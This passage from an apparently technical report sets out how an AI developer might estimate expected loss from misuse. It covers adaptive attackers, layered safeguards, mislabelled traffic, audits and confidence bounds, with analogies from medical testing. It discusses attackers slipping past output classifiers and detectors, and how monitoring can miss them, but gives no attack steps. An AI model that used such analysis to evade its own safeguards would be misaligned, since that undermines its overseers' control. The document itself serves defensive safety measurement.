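In the second row, the improvement only makes attackers work harder. The adaptive share of traffic also doubles, which the developer could mistake for a wave of new attackers. Shares measured under one set of safeguards may therefore be wrong for the next. The 2025 misuse safety case accounts for part of this by letting novices give up as the work grows, but it treats the number who start as fixed.

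Publishing the estimate can change attackers' behaviour too. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker avoids whatever the defender ranks as most likely, so the ranking becomes wrong as soon as the attacker sees it. But openness can also deter attacks, as the two-plan example shows. If that attacker could test both plans beforehand, the chance of any attack would fall to 72%, because sometimes neither plan would work. A developer might likewise benefit from letting attackers know that its safeguards are strong.

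Brown and Cox criticised Ezell's work on terrorism risk. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts estimating the probability of an attack already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Both are partly right. A developer can predict that attackers will probe its safeguards, and can pay a red team to probe them first, but it can't list the weaknesses that only an attacker has found.

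A two-level model is one way to include attackers' choices. Cox's article recommends it in a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against that response. Adversarial risk analysis also accounts for the defender's uncertainty about what attackers want and believe. The analyst simulates many possible attackers, lets each choose its best option, and uses the proportion who choose a given attack as the probability of that attack.

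Suppose each simulated attacker goes ahead only if J is above some personal minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. At a J of 0.4, half of them go ahead, and at 0.2, a quarter do. Halving J halves the number of attempts and cuts the loss to a quarter, as in the last row of the table. The result depends entirely on the assumed minimums, and a developer would have little evidence for them. Still, writing them down is better than using a fixed number of attempts, which makes an unstated assumption about attackers' behaviour.

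Brown and Cox prefer robust optimisation when the defender can't know what attackers will learn. The defender considers every plausible set of attack probabilities and picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the developer must choose between the improvement above and removing the most dangerous material from the training data, which leaves J at 0.4 but cuts L to 3,000. If attackers couldn't compensate for the missing material with more requests, removing it would leave a loss of 1,200,000. The improvement would leave a smaller loss of 1,000,000 if attempts stayed fixed, but that loss could be as high as 2,000,000, so the robust choice is to remove the material.

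This answers the objection better than a single corrected forecast would, because the developer doesn't need to know how attackers will react. But the result depends on which reactions the developer considers plausible. If the developer allowed for attackers who triple their efforts no matter what it does, few safeguards would look worthwhile.

### Forecasting the total directly

A developer could instead ask experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly loss directly. Each factor in the model adds error. If the adaptive population's share, J and L are each too low by a factor of two, the estimated loss from that population is too low by a factor of eight. A direct forecast can also include routes to harm that the model omits and correlations that nobody has written down.

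Righetti's review provides a rare comparison of the two approaches for AI misuse. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, first estimated each factor. They then saw the result the model calculated from their answers and gave an overall estimate. Several departed from the model's result, but it was usually close to their overall estimates. As a group, they put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, somewhat below Righetti's second figure of 1.0%.

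This is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and saw the model's answer just before giving their own, so agreement was likely. Righetti also found that one of the model's more severe scenarios roughly matched a larger survey whose participants hadn't seen his estimates, but he had used that survey when choosing the model's inputs. Nobody can check either method against real outcomes, because attacks of this kind haven't happened.

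The overall estimates also show a weakness of direct forecasts, which may not be consistent with each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If epidemics were equally deadly in both cases, expected deaths should have tripled too. Each expert may have been consistent, since medians from a small group can diverge like this, but a reader can't tell what the group believed about severity.

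Forecasts of what adversaries will do have a poor record. Brown and Cox, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, claim that expert predictions of political and military decisions tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. This is a problem for direct forecasts, which consist entirely of such judgement, and for decomposition wherever experts supply the inputs. In a decomposed misuse estimate, it mostly affects L and the estimates of how attackers will react. The developer can measure J and the shares, though imperfectly, and a direct forecast would discard those measurements or mix them with guesses.

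A developer also can't use a direct forecast to decide which safeguard to improve, so the forecast is more useful as a check on the total. Suppose forecasters who know the system put the expected loss at 0.5 per hazardous request, while the model gives 2.02. If they accept the other inputs, they must believe either that L for adaptive attackers is about 1,200 instead of 5,000, or that these attackers get through about 10% of the time instead of 40%. A red team can test the second explanation. If its attacks still pass 40% of the time, the disagreement is about severity, and the forecasters should explain why they expect a passed request to do so much less harm.

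## What happens to the total when attackers are counted as benign

The total of 2.02 in the running example assumes that the labeller assigns every request to the right population. A hazardous request from an adaptive attacker adds 2,000 units of expected loss, because it passes 40% of the time and has an L of 5,000, while one from an incidental user adds 0.005. If the labeller puts an attacker's request in the incidental population, the estimate leaves out nearly all of its risk.

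### The size of the error

Suppose the labeller records a fraction m of adaptive requests as incidental, and the developer gets J and L from other sources, such as a red team and a severity model. The estimate then falls by

m × π × (J × L for attackers − J × L for incidental users)

where π is the adaptive share. In the example this is m × 0.001 × 2,000, or 2m:

| Share of adaptive requests labelled incidental (m) | Estimated loss per hazardous request |
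|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

Labelling the attackers as opportunists would be almost as bad, since an opportunistic request adds only 1.8.

The formula treats the missed attackers as typical, but the most capable attackers are probably also the best at looking harmless. In the earlier hypothetical split, organised teams sent a tenth of adaptive requests and the true total was 2.9. If the labeller misses only those teams, m is just 0.1, but the estimate falls by two-thirds, to about 0.97.

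Counting harmless requests as attacks matters just as much. If the labeller marks 0.1% of incidental requests as adaptive, 989 harmless requests each count as 2,000 units, which adds 1.98 to the total and nearly doubles it, to 4.00. Mislabelling 1% of incidental requests would raise the total by almost 20, while missing every attacker can lower it by at most 2.00.

The two errors can also cancel. If the labeller misses 500 adaptive requests and wrongly flags 500 incidental ones, the total is still 2.02, although half the requests in the adaptive group come from people like the nurse and the novelist. If a developer then removed only the false positives, the labels would be more accurate, but the total would drop to 1.02 and become less accurate. According to Dobi and colleagues, labelling errors tend to push measured rates up when violations are rare, so Pinterest treats an unexpected rise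 as suspect until someone has checked it. A developer who checked only the rises in measured misuse could easily make the total less accurate by accident, because they would keep removing false positives and never look for missed attackers.

The error also depends on where J comes from. Suppose the developer measures J on the requests labelled adaptive instead of taking it from a red team. With 989 incidental requests mislabelled as adaptive, that group has 1,989 requests and about 405 passes, so its J falls to 0.20 and the total is 2.05, close to the true value. Measuring J on the labelled traffic nearly corrects for false positives because harmless requests seldom pass. It doesn't correct for missed attackers, whose passes are counted in the incidental group.

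### Why the incidental group still looks normal

Counting half the attackers as incidental users adds 500 requests and 200 passes to a group that already has 989,000 requests and 4,945 passes. The group's joint miss rate rises from 0.500% to 0.520%.

A developer would have to test nearly a million requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and would also need to know that the rate without attackers was exactly 0.500%. Pinterest's monitoring, which labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The 4% change here is smaller than that. Monitoring for changes would also miss attackers who have been hidden since the system's release, because the rate would not have changed.

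A test for dependence between the layers wouldn't reveal the attackers counted as benign either. The correlation between the layers' misses, φ, would rise from 0 to about 0.003 in the contaminated group, which is well below the chance variation in a sample of 10,000.

The average harm per passed request does change, rising from 1 to about 195. But the developer can't see that harm, because it believed the group contained no attackers and so gave the group an L of 1.

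### When the safeguards supply the labels

The worst case is the circular labelling described earlier, where the developer identifies attackers by whether a safeguard stopped them. The developer then counts the 600 blocked adaptive requests as adaptive but puts the 400 that passed every layer in the incidental population.

Every recorded attacker appears blocked, so J for the adaptive population is zero and that population adds nothing to the total. The 400 real passes count as harmless, with an L of 1, and the estimate drops from 2.02 to 0.023. If the developer identifies opportunists the same way, the estimate drops to 0.006.

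The estimate also barely changes with the quality of the safeguards. If both layers failed completely against adaptive attackers, the true loss would rise to 5.02, but the estimate would rise only from 0.023 to 0.024. No adaptive request would appear in the records, and the developer might conclude that attackers had lost interest.

Most of the underestimate comes from using the same labels for both the share and J. Combining the faulty share of 0.0006 with a J of 0.4 from a red team would give an estimate of 1.22, which is still too low but over 50 times higher than 0.023.

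Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. It arises when the test they are evaluating helps determine the diagnosis they judge it against, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes the test look more accurate than it is. Its example is a study of scans for detecting faulty shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if doctors decided to operate on it, and doctors often use scans to decide that.

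The same review describes a less obvious problem, diagnostic review bias, in which a positive result makes the person checking it search harder for disease. An investigator who knows that the output classifier flagged a conversation may read it more suspiciously than a conversation that passed. The safeguards would then influence the labels even if the investigator read a random sample of traffic.

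### Why the Rogan–Gladen correction can fail

The Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust the share for missed attackers only if the developer knows the labeller's recall. If false positives are under control, a wrong recall figure multiplies the share by

true recall ÷ assumed recall

In the earlier example, the labeller's recall was 80% on caught attackers but 20% on attackers in general, so the corrected share was a quarter of the true one. With that share, the total would be 0.52. If the labeller had produced the list of caught attackers, its recall on that list would be 100% and the correction would change nothing.

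Chen and colleagues assume that the choice of which items to check does not depend on their true status or the labeller's verdict. A list of caught attackers violates both conditions, since it contains only attackers and over-represents those the labeller can recognise.

Recall on known attacks can be a poor guide to recall on unfamiliar ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors of hijacked AI agents on one collection of recorded sessions and tested them on another. None did better than chance, even though one type was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the second collection. Only one of the eleven published evaluations they reviewed tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

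Medicine has a standard correction for this problem too. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical screening programme for 500 patients. Scans look abnormal in 100 patients, and doctors biopsy 75 of them and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5 cancers. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. This overstates recall because doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of the others. Applying the cancer rate in each group to everyone in it gives 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, for a corrected recall of about 57%.

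This correction depends heavily on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had a confirmed diagnosis. Their corrected measure of overall test accuracy was about right on average, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

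A misuse developer would have the same difficulty. Suppose the labeller has correctly recorded 500 adaptive requests and missed another 500, and investigators who make no mistakes check 3,000 random requests from the incidental group:

| Adaptive requests found | Estimated number hidden | Estimated recall | Estimated total | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.02 | 22% |
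| 1 | 330 | 60% | 1.68 | 33% |
| 2 | 660 | 43% | 2.34 | 25% |
| 3 | 990 | 34% | 3.00 | 13% |

Each request found changes the total by 0.66. The audit is unbiased, but it is far too small to give a precise estimate.

### A break-even test

The developer may not need a precise estimate. Suppose its estimate is 1.02, and it will release the system only if the expected loss is below 3 per hazardous request. It can calculate how common hidden attackers would have to be among the requests labelled incidental to reach that limit:

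(limit − estimate) ÷ (share labelled incidental × 2,000) = 1.98 ÷ (0.9895 × 2,000) ≈ 0.001

The limit is therefore about 1 in 1,000, or 990 hidden requests. By the rule of three, auditing about 3,000 random requests from that group and finding no attackers would rule out a rate this high at 95% confidence, if the investigators recognise every attacker.

In the example, only 500 adaptive requests are hidden and the true total, 2.02, is under the limit. Yet an audit of 3,000 requests has a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. That wouldn't prove that the loss exceeds the limit, but the audit could no longer rule it out. A larger audit can allow for some findings. If the developer checks 19,500 requests and accepts up to 12 from attackers, it keeps the 95% confidence and has about an 80% chance of passing. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method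 by Cameron and Baldock for setting such cut-offs when a test for animal disease is imperfect.

Imperfect recall makes the audit larger. If the investigators recognise a fraction r of the hidden attackers' requests, an audit with no findings has to cover 3,000 ÷ r requests:

| Investigators' recall on hidden attackers | Requests to audit with none found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 3,750 |
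| 50% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 15,000 |

The relevant recall is the investigators' recall on attackers the labeller has already missed, who are probably harder to recognise than average. The labeller and the investigators can fail together, just as two safeguards can. Suppose that, of all adaptive requests, the labeller misses half and the investigators would miss a fifth. If the misses are independent, the investigators recognise 80% of the requests the labeller missed. In the worst case, the labeller also missed every request the investigators miss, so the investigators recognise only 60% and the audit needs 5,000 requests.

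Careful readers miss things. In the food-ordering study by Zhang and colleagues, two people separately read the same 80 conversations without seeing the automatic judge's scores. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed.

False positives can also make an audit fail if it allows no findings. If the investigators wrongly identify 1 in 1,000 incidental requests as adaptive, an audit of 3,000 has only a 5% chance of finding nothing, even when no attackers are hidden among them. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates the same effect for a parasitic disease. With a test that is wrong for 2% of uninfected cases, a region with no infections has only a 13% chance of being declared free of the disease on 100 samples if no positives are allowed.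 With 7,500 samples and an allowance of up to 187 positives, the chance is 99.9%. A developer can also have a second investigator check each finding, which takes little work if there are few.

The break-even point also depends on which attackers are counted as benign. A request from one of the organised teams carries an expected loss of 19,550, so the total would reach the limit if about 1 in 10,000 of the requests counted as benign came from these teams. Ruling that out would take an audit of about 29,000 of those requests that finds none from the teams.

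Auditing only passed requests is much more efficient. At the limit of 3, about 400 of the 5,300 passed requests labelled incidental would come from attackers, or 7.4%. If a random audit of about 40 of these 5,300 requests found no attackers, it would rule out a share that high at 95% confidence. The developer also doesn't need to know how often the hidden attackers get through. But the passed requests are hard to find, because no safeguard flagged them and the labeller has to recognise them as hazardous among everything else the system answered. Requests that attackers disguise well enough to look harmless won't be in the sample.

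### Remedies and their costs

The first remedy is to label requests independently of the safeguards. Investigators can read a random sample of requests without seeing which safeguards were triggered or whether the user received an answer. Pinterest uses a separate model for measurement and takes no enforcement action based on its labels. An AI developer would probably want to ban an attacker it discovered, but it can record the label first and act afterwards. This requires a second review process, which duplicates some existing moderation work and intrudes on users' privacy.

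Independent labels can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for dental infections, distinguishes a reference diagnosis that is independent of the image the AI sees from one that is accurate. A dentist who reads a separate 3D scan without seeing the original X-ray gives an independent diagnosis, but such scans miss about a tenth of infections. Similarly, hiding the classifier's verdict from an investigator prevents circularity but doesn't help the investigator recognise a skilled attacker.

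Of these remedies, only random audits of unflagged traffic sample hidden attackers directly. They take a lot of work because nearly everything they examine is harmless, and a small or non-random sample weakens the result. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers checked 29 chat messages that automatic detectors had passed as clean and found mistreatment in four. The 95% interval for that rate is 5.5% to 31%, and it may be too narrow because the messages came from one part of the dataset rather than a random sample of the whole.

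Even a large audit programme can miss much of what people try to hide. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts the results of its tax audits for income that examiners failed to detect. The adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals fail to report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS hasn't analysed what drives this estimate of undetected income, so the adjustment is uncertain.

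Planted test accounts measure recall directly. With an estimate of 1.02 and a limit of 3, the labeller needs to find at least 34% of adaptive requests, because at the limit there would be 1,490 of them, 500 recorded and 990 hidden. Suppose a red team runs 50 realistic attacks through ordinary accounts, each with about the same number of requests, and the labeller recognises 25. Its recall on such attacks is then between about 36% and 64%, and the low end is just above the required 34%. Fifty attacks would therefore answer the same question as an audit of thousands of requests, but only if real attackers are no harder to recognise than the red team. The developer has to pay skilled testers, give them accounts with plausible histories and remove their requests from the traffic counts. It should also keep the attacks secret from the people who build the labeller, who may otherwise learn to recognise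 the red team instead of attackers.

Evidence of harm can also arrive later, through a police investigation, a victim's report or a tip from another company. The developer can then check how it labelled the attacker's requests at the time. In the earlier two-list example, automated monitoring had identified only 12 of the 40 attackers known from outside tips. A labeller with that 30% recall would fall short of the required 34%. This evidence takes little effort to use, but the developer may wait years for it and must keep old labels and enough account history to link them to a person. It is most useful for frequent crimes such as fraud. For a catastrophe with a 0.4% yearly chance, there will probably be no outcomes to learn from. Outside evidence also mostly covers attackers who were caught elsewhere, so it is a selective sample.

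### Reporting a range

When none of these remedies establishes the labeller's recall, the developer can report every total consistent with the evidence, an approach statisticians call partial identification. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply it to language models used as labellers. They prove that without outside evidence about the models' accuracy, the labels are consistent with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Asking several models, or one model many times, doesn't help if the errors can be correlated, because the answers may all miss the same attackers.

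A minimum value for recall is enough to give an upper limit:

share ≤ observed rate ÷ minimum recall

In the example, the labeller records 500 adaptive requests in a million. If its recall is at least 30%, the share is at most 0.17%. If investigators have also confirmed all 500, the total lies between 1.02 and 3.36. If some of the 500 were false positives, the lower limit would fall, but the upper limit would still hold because false positives can only raise the observed rate. The 30% minimum has to hold for the actual attackers in the traffic, so estimating it from caught attackers would again make the upper limit too low.

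The people who check the labeller make mistakes too. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the possible range of prevalence when the test used as the standard is imperfect. It shows that recall and the false positive rate have to be varied together, because some combinations of their extreme values can't occur. Varying them separately can make the range much wider than necessary.

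A study from the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much the assumptions matter. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) argue against publishing single figures that rest on poorly justified assumptions. In early April 2020, health services had tested only about 0.5% of people in Illinois. Manski and Molinari assumed that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, the infection rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 51.7%.

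Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects that the second assumption largely determines the answer. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, no data could bring the upper limit below 40%. Stoye instead sets limits on the test's recall and on how strongly testing targets infected people, which gives much lower upper limits from the same data.

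A developer can use Stoye's method when investigators have checked only suspicious traffic. In the earlier sampling example, 20,000 requests had high risk scores and 800 of them were adaptive. Suppose investigators check all 20,000 without mistakes but none of the other 980,000. Let κ be the number of times higher the odds of a high score are for an adaptive request than for any other. If γ is the adaptive share among the checked requests (4%) and τ is the fraction checked (2%), the overall share is

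γ × [1 + (κ − 1) × τ × (1 − γ)] ÷ [κ × (1 − γ) + γ]

The share falls as κ rises, so a minimum value for κ gives an upper limit:

| Minimum κ | Upper limit on the adaptive share | Upper limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 80 |
| 10 | 0.49% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.12% | 2.4 |

The 800 attackers' requests already found set a lower limit of 1.62 on the total. The true κ in the example is about 200, but the developer can't learn that from the high-scoring requests alone.

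For Covid-19, it was reasonable to assume that κ was at least 1, because people with symptoms were more likely to be tested. Attackers try to avoid attention, so careful ones might be less likely to get a high score than a nurse asking openly about lethal doses. κ could then be below 1, and even 4% would not be an upper limit. The developer would have to check some low-scoring traffic to give any useful limit.

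*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar policy for language models that grade AI agents. An evaluator should correct a grader's results only where the grader's error rates were measured on cases like those being graded, and should otherwise report a range. For misuse, this means using a single corrected total only if recall was measured on the kinds of attacker in the traffic.

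With a minimum recall of 30%, the range from 1.02 to 3.36 includes the limit of 3, which leaves the release decision open. The developer could run more planted attacks or a larger audit to see whether recall is at least 34%. It could also lower the joint miss rate for adaptive attackers from 40% to 35%, which would reduce the upper end to about 2.9 if the attackers didn't respond by trying more often.
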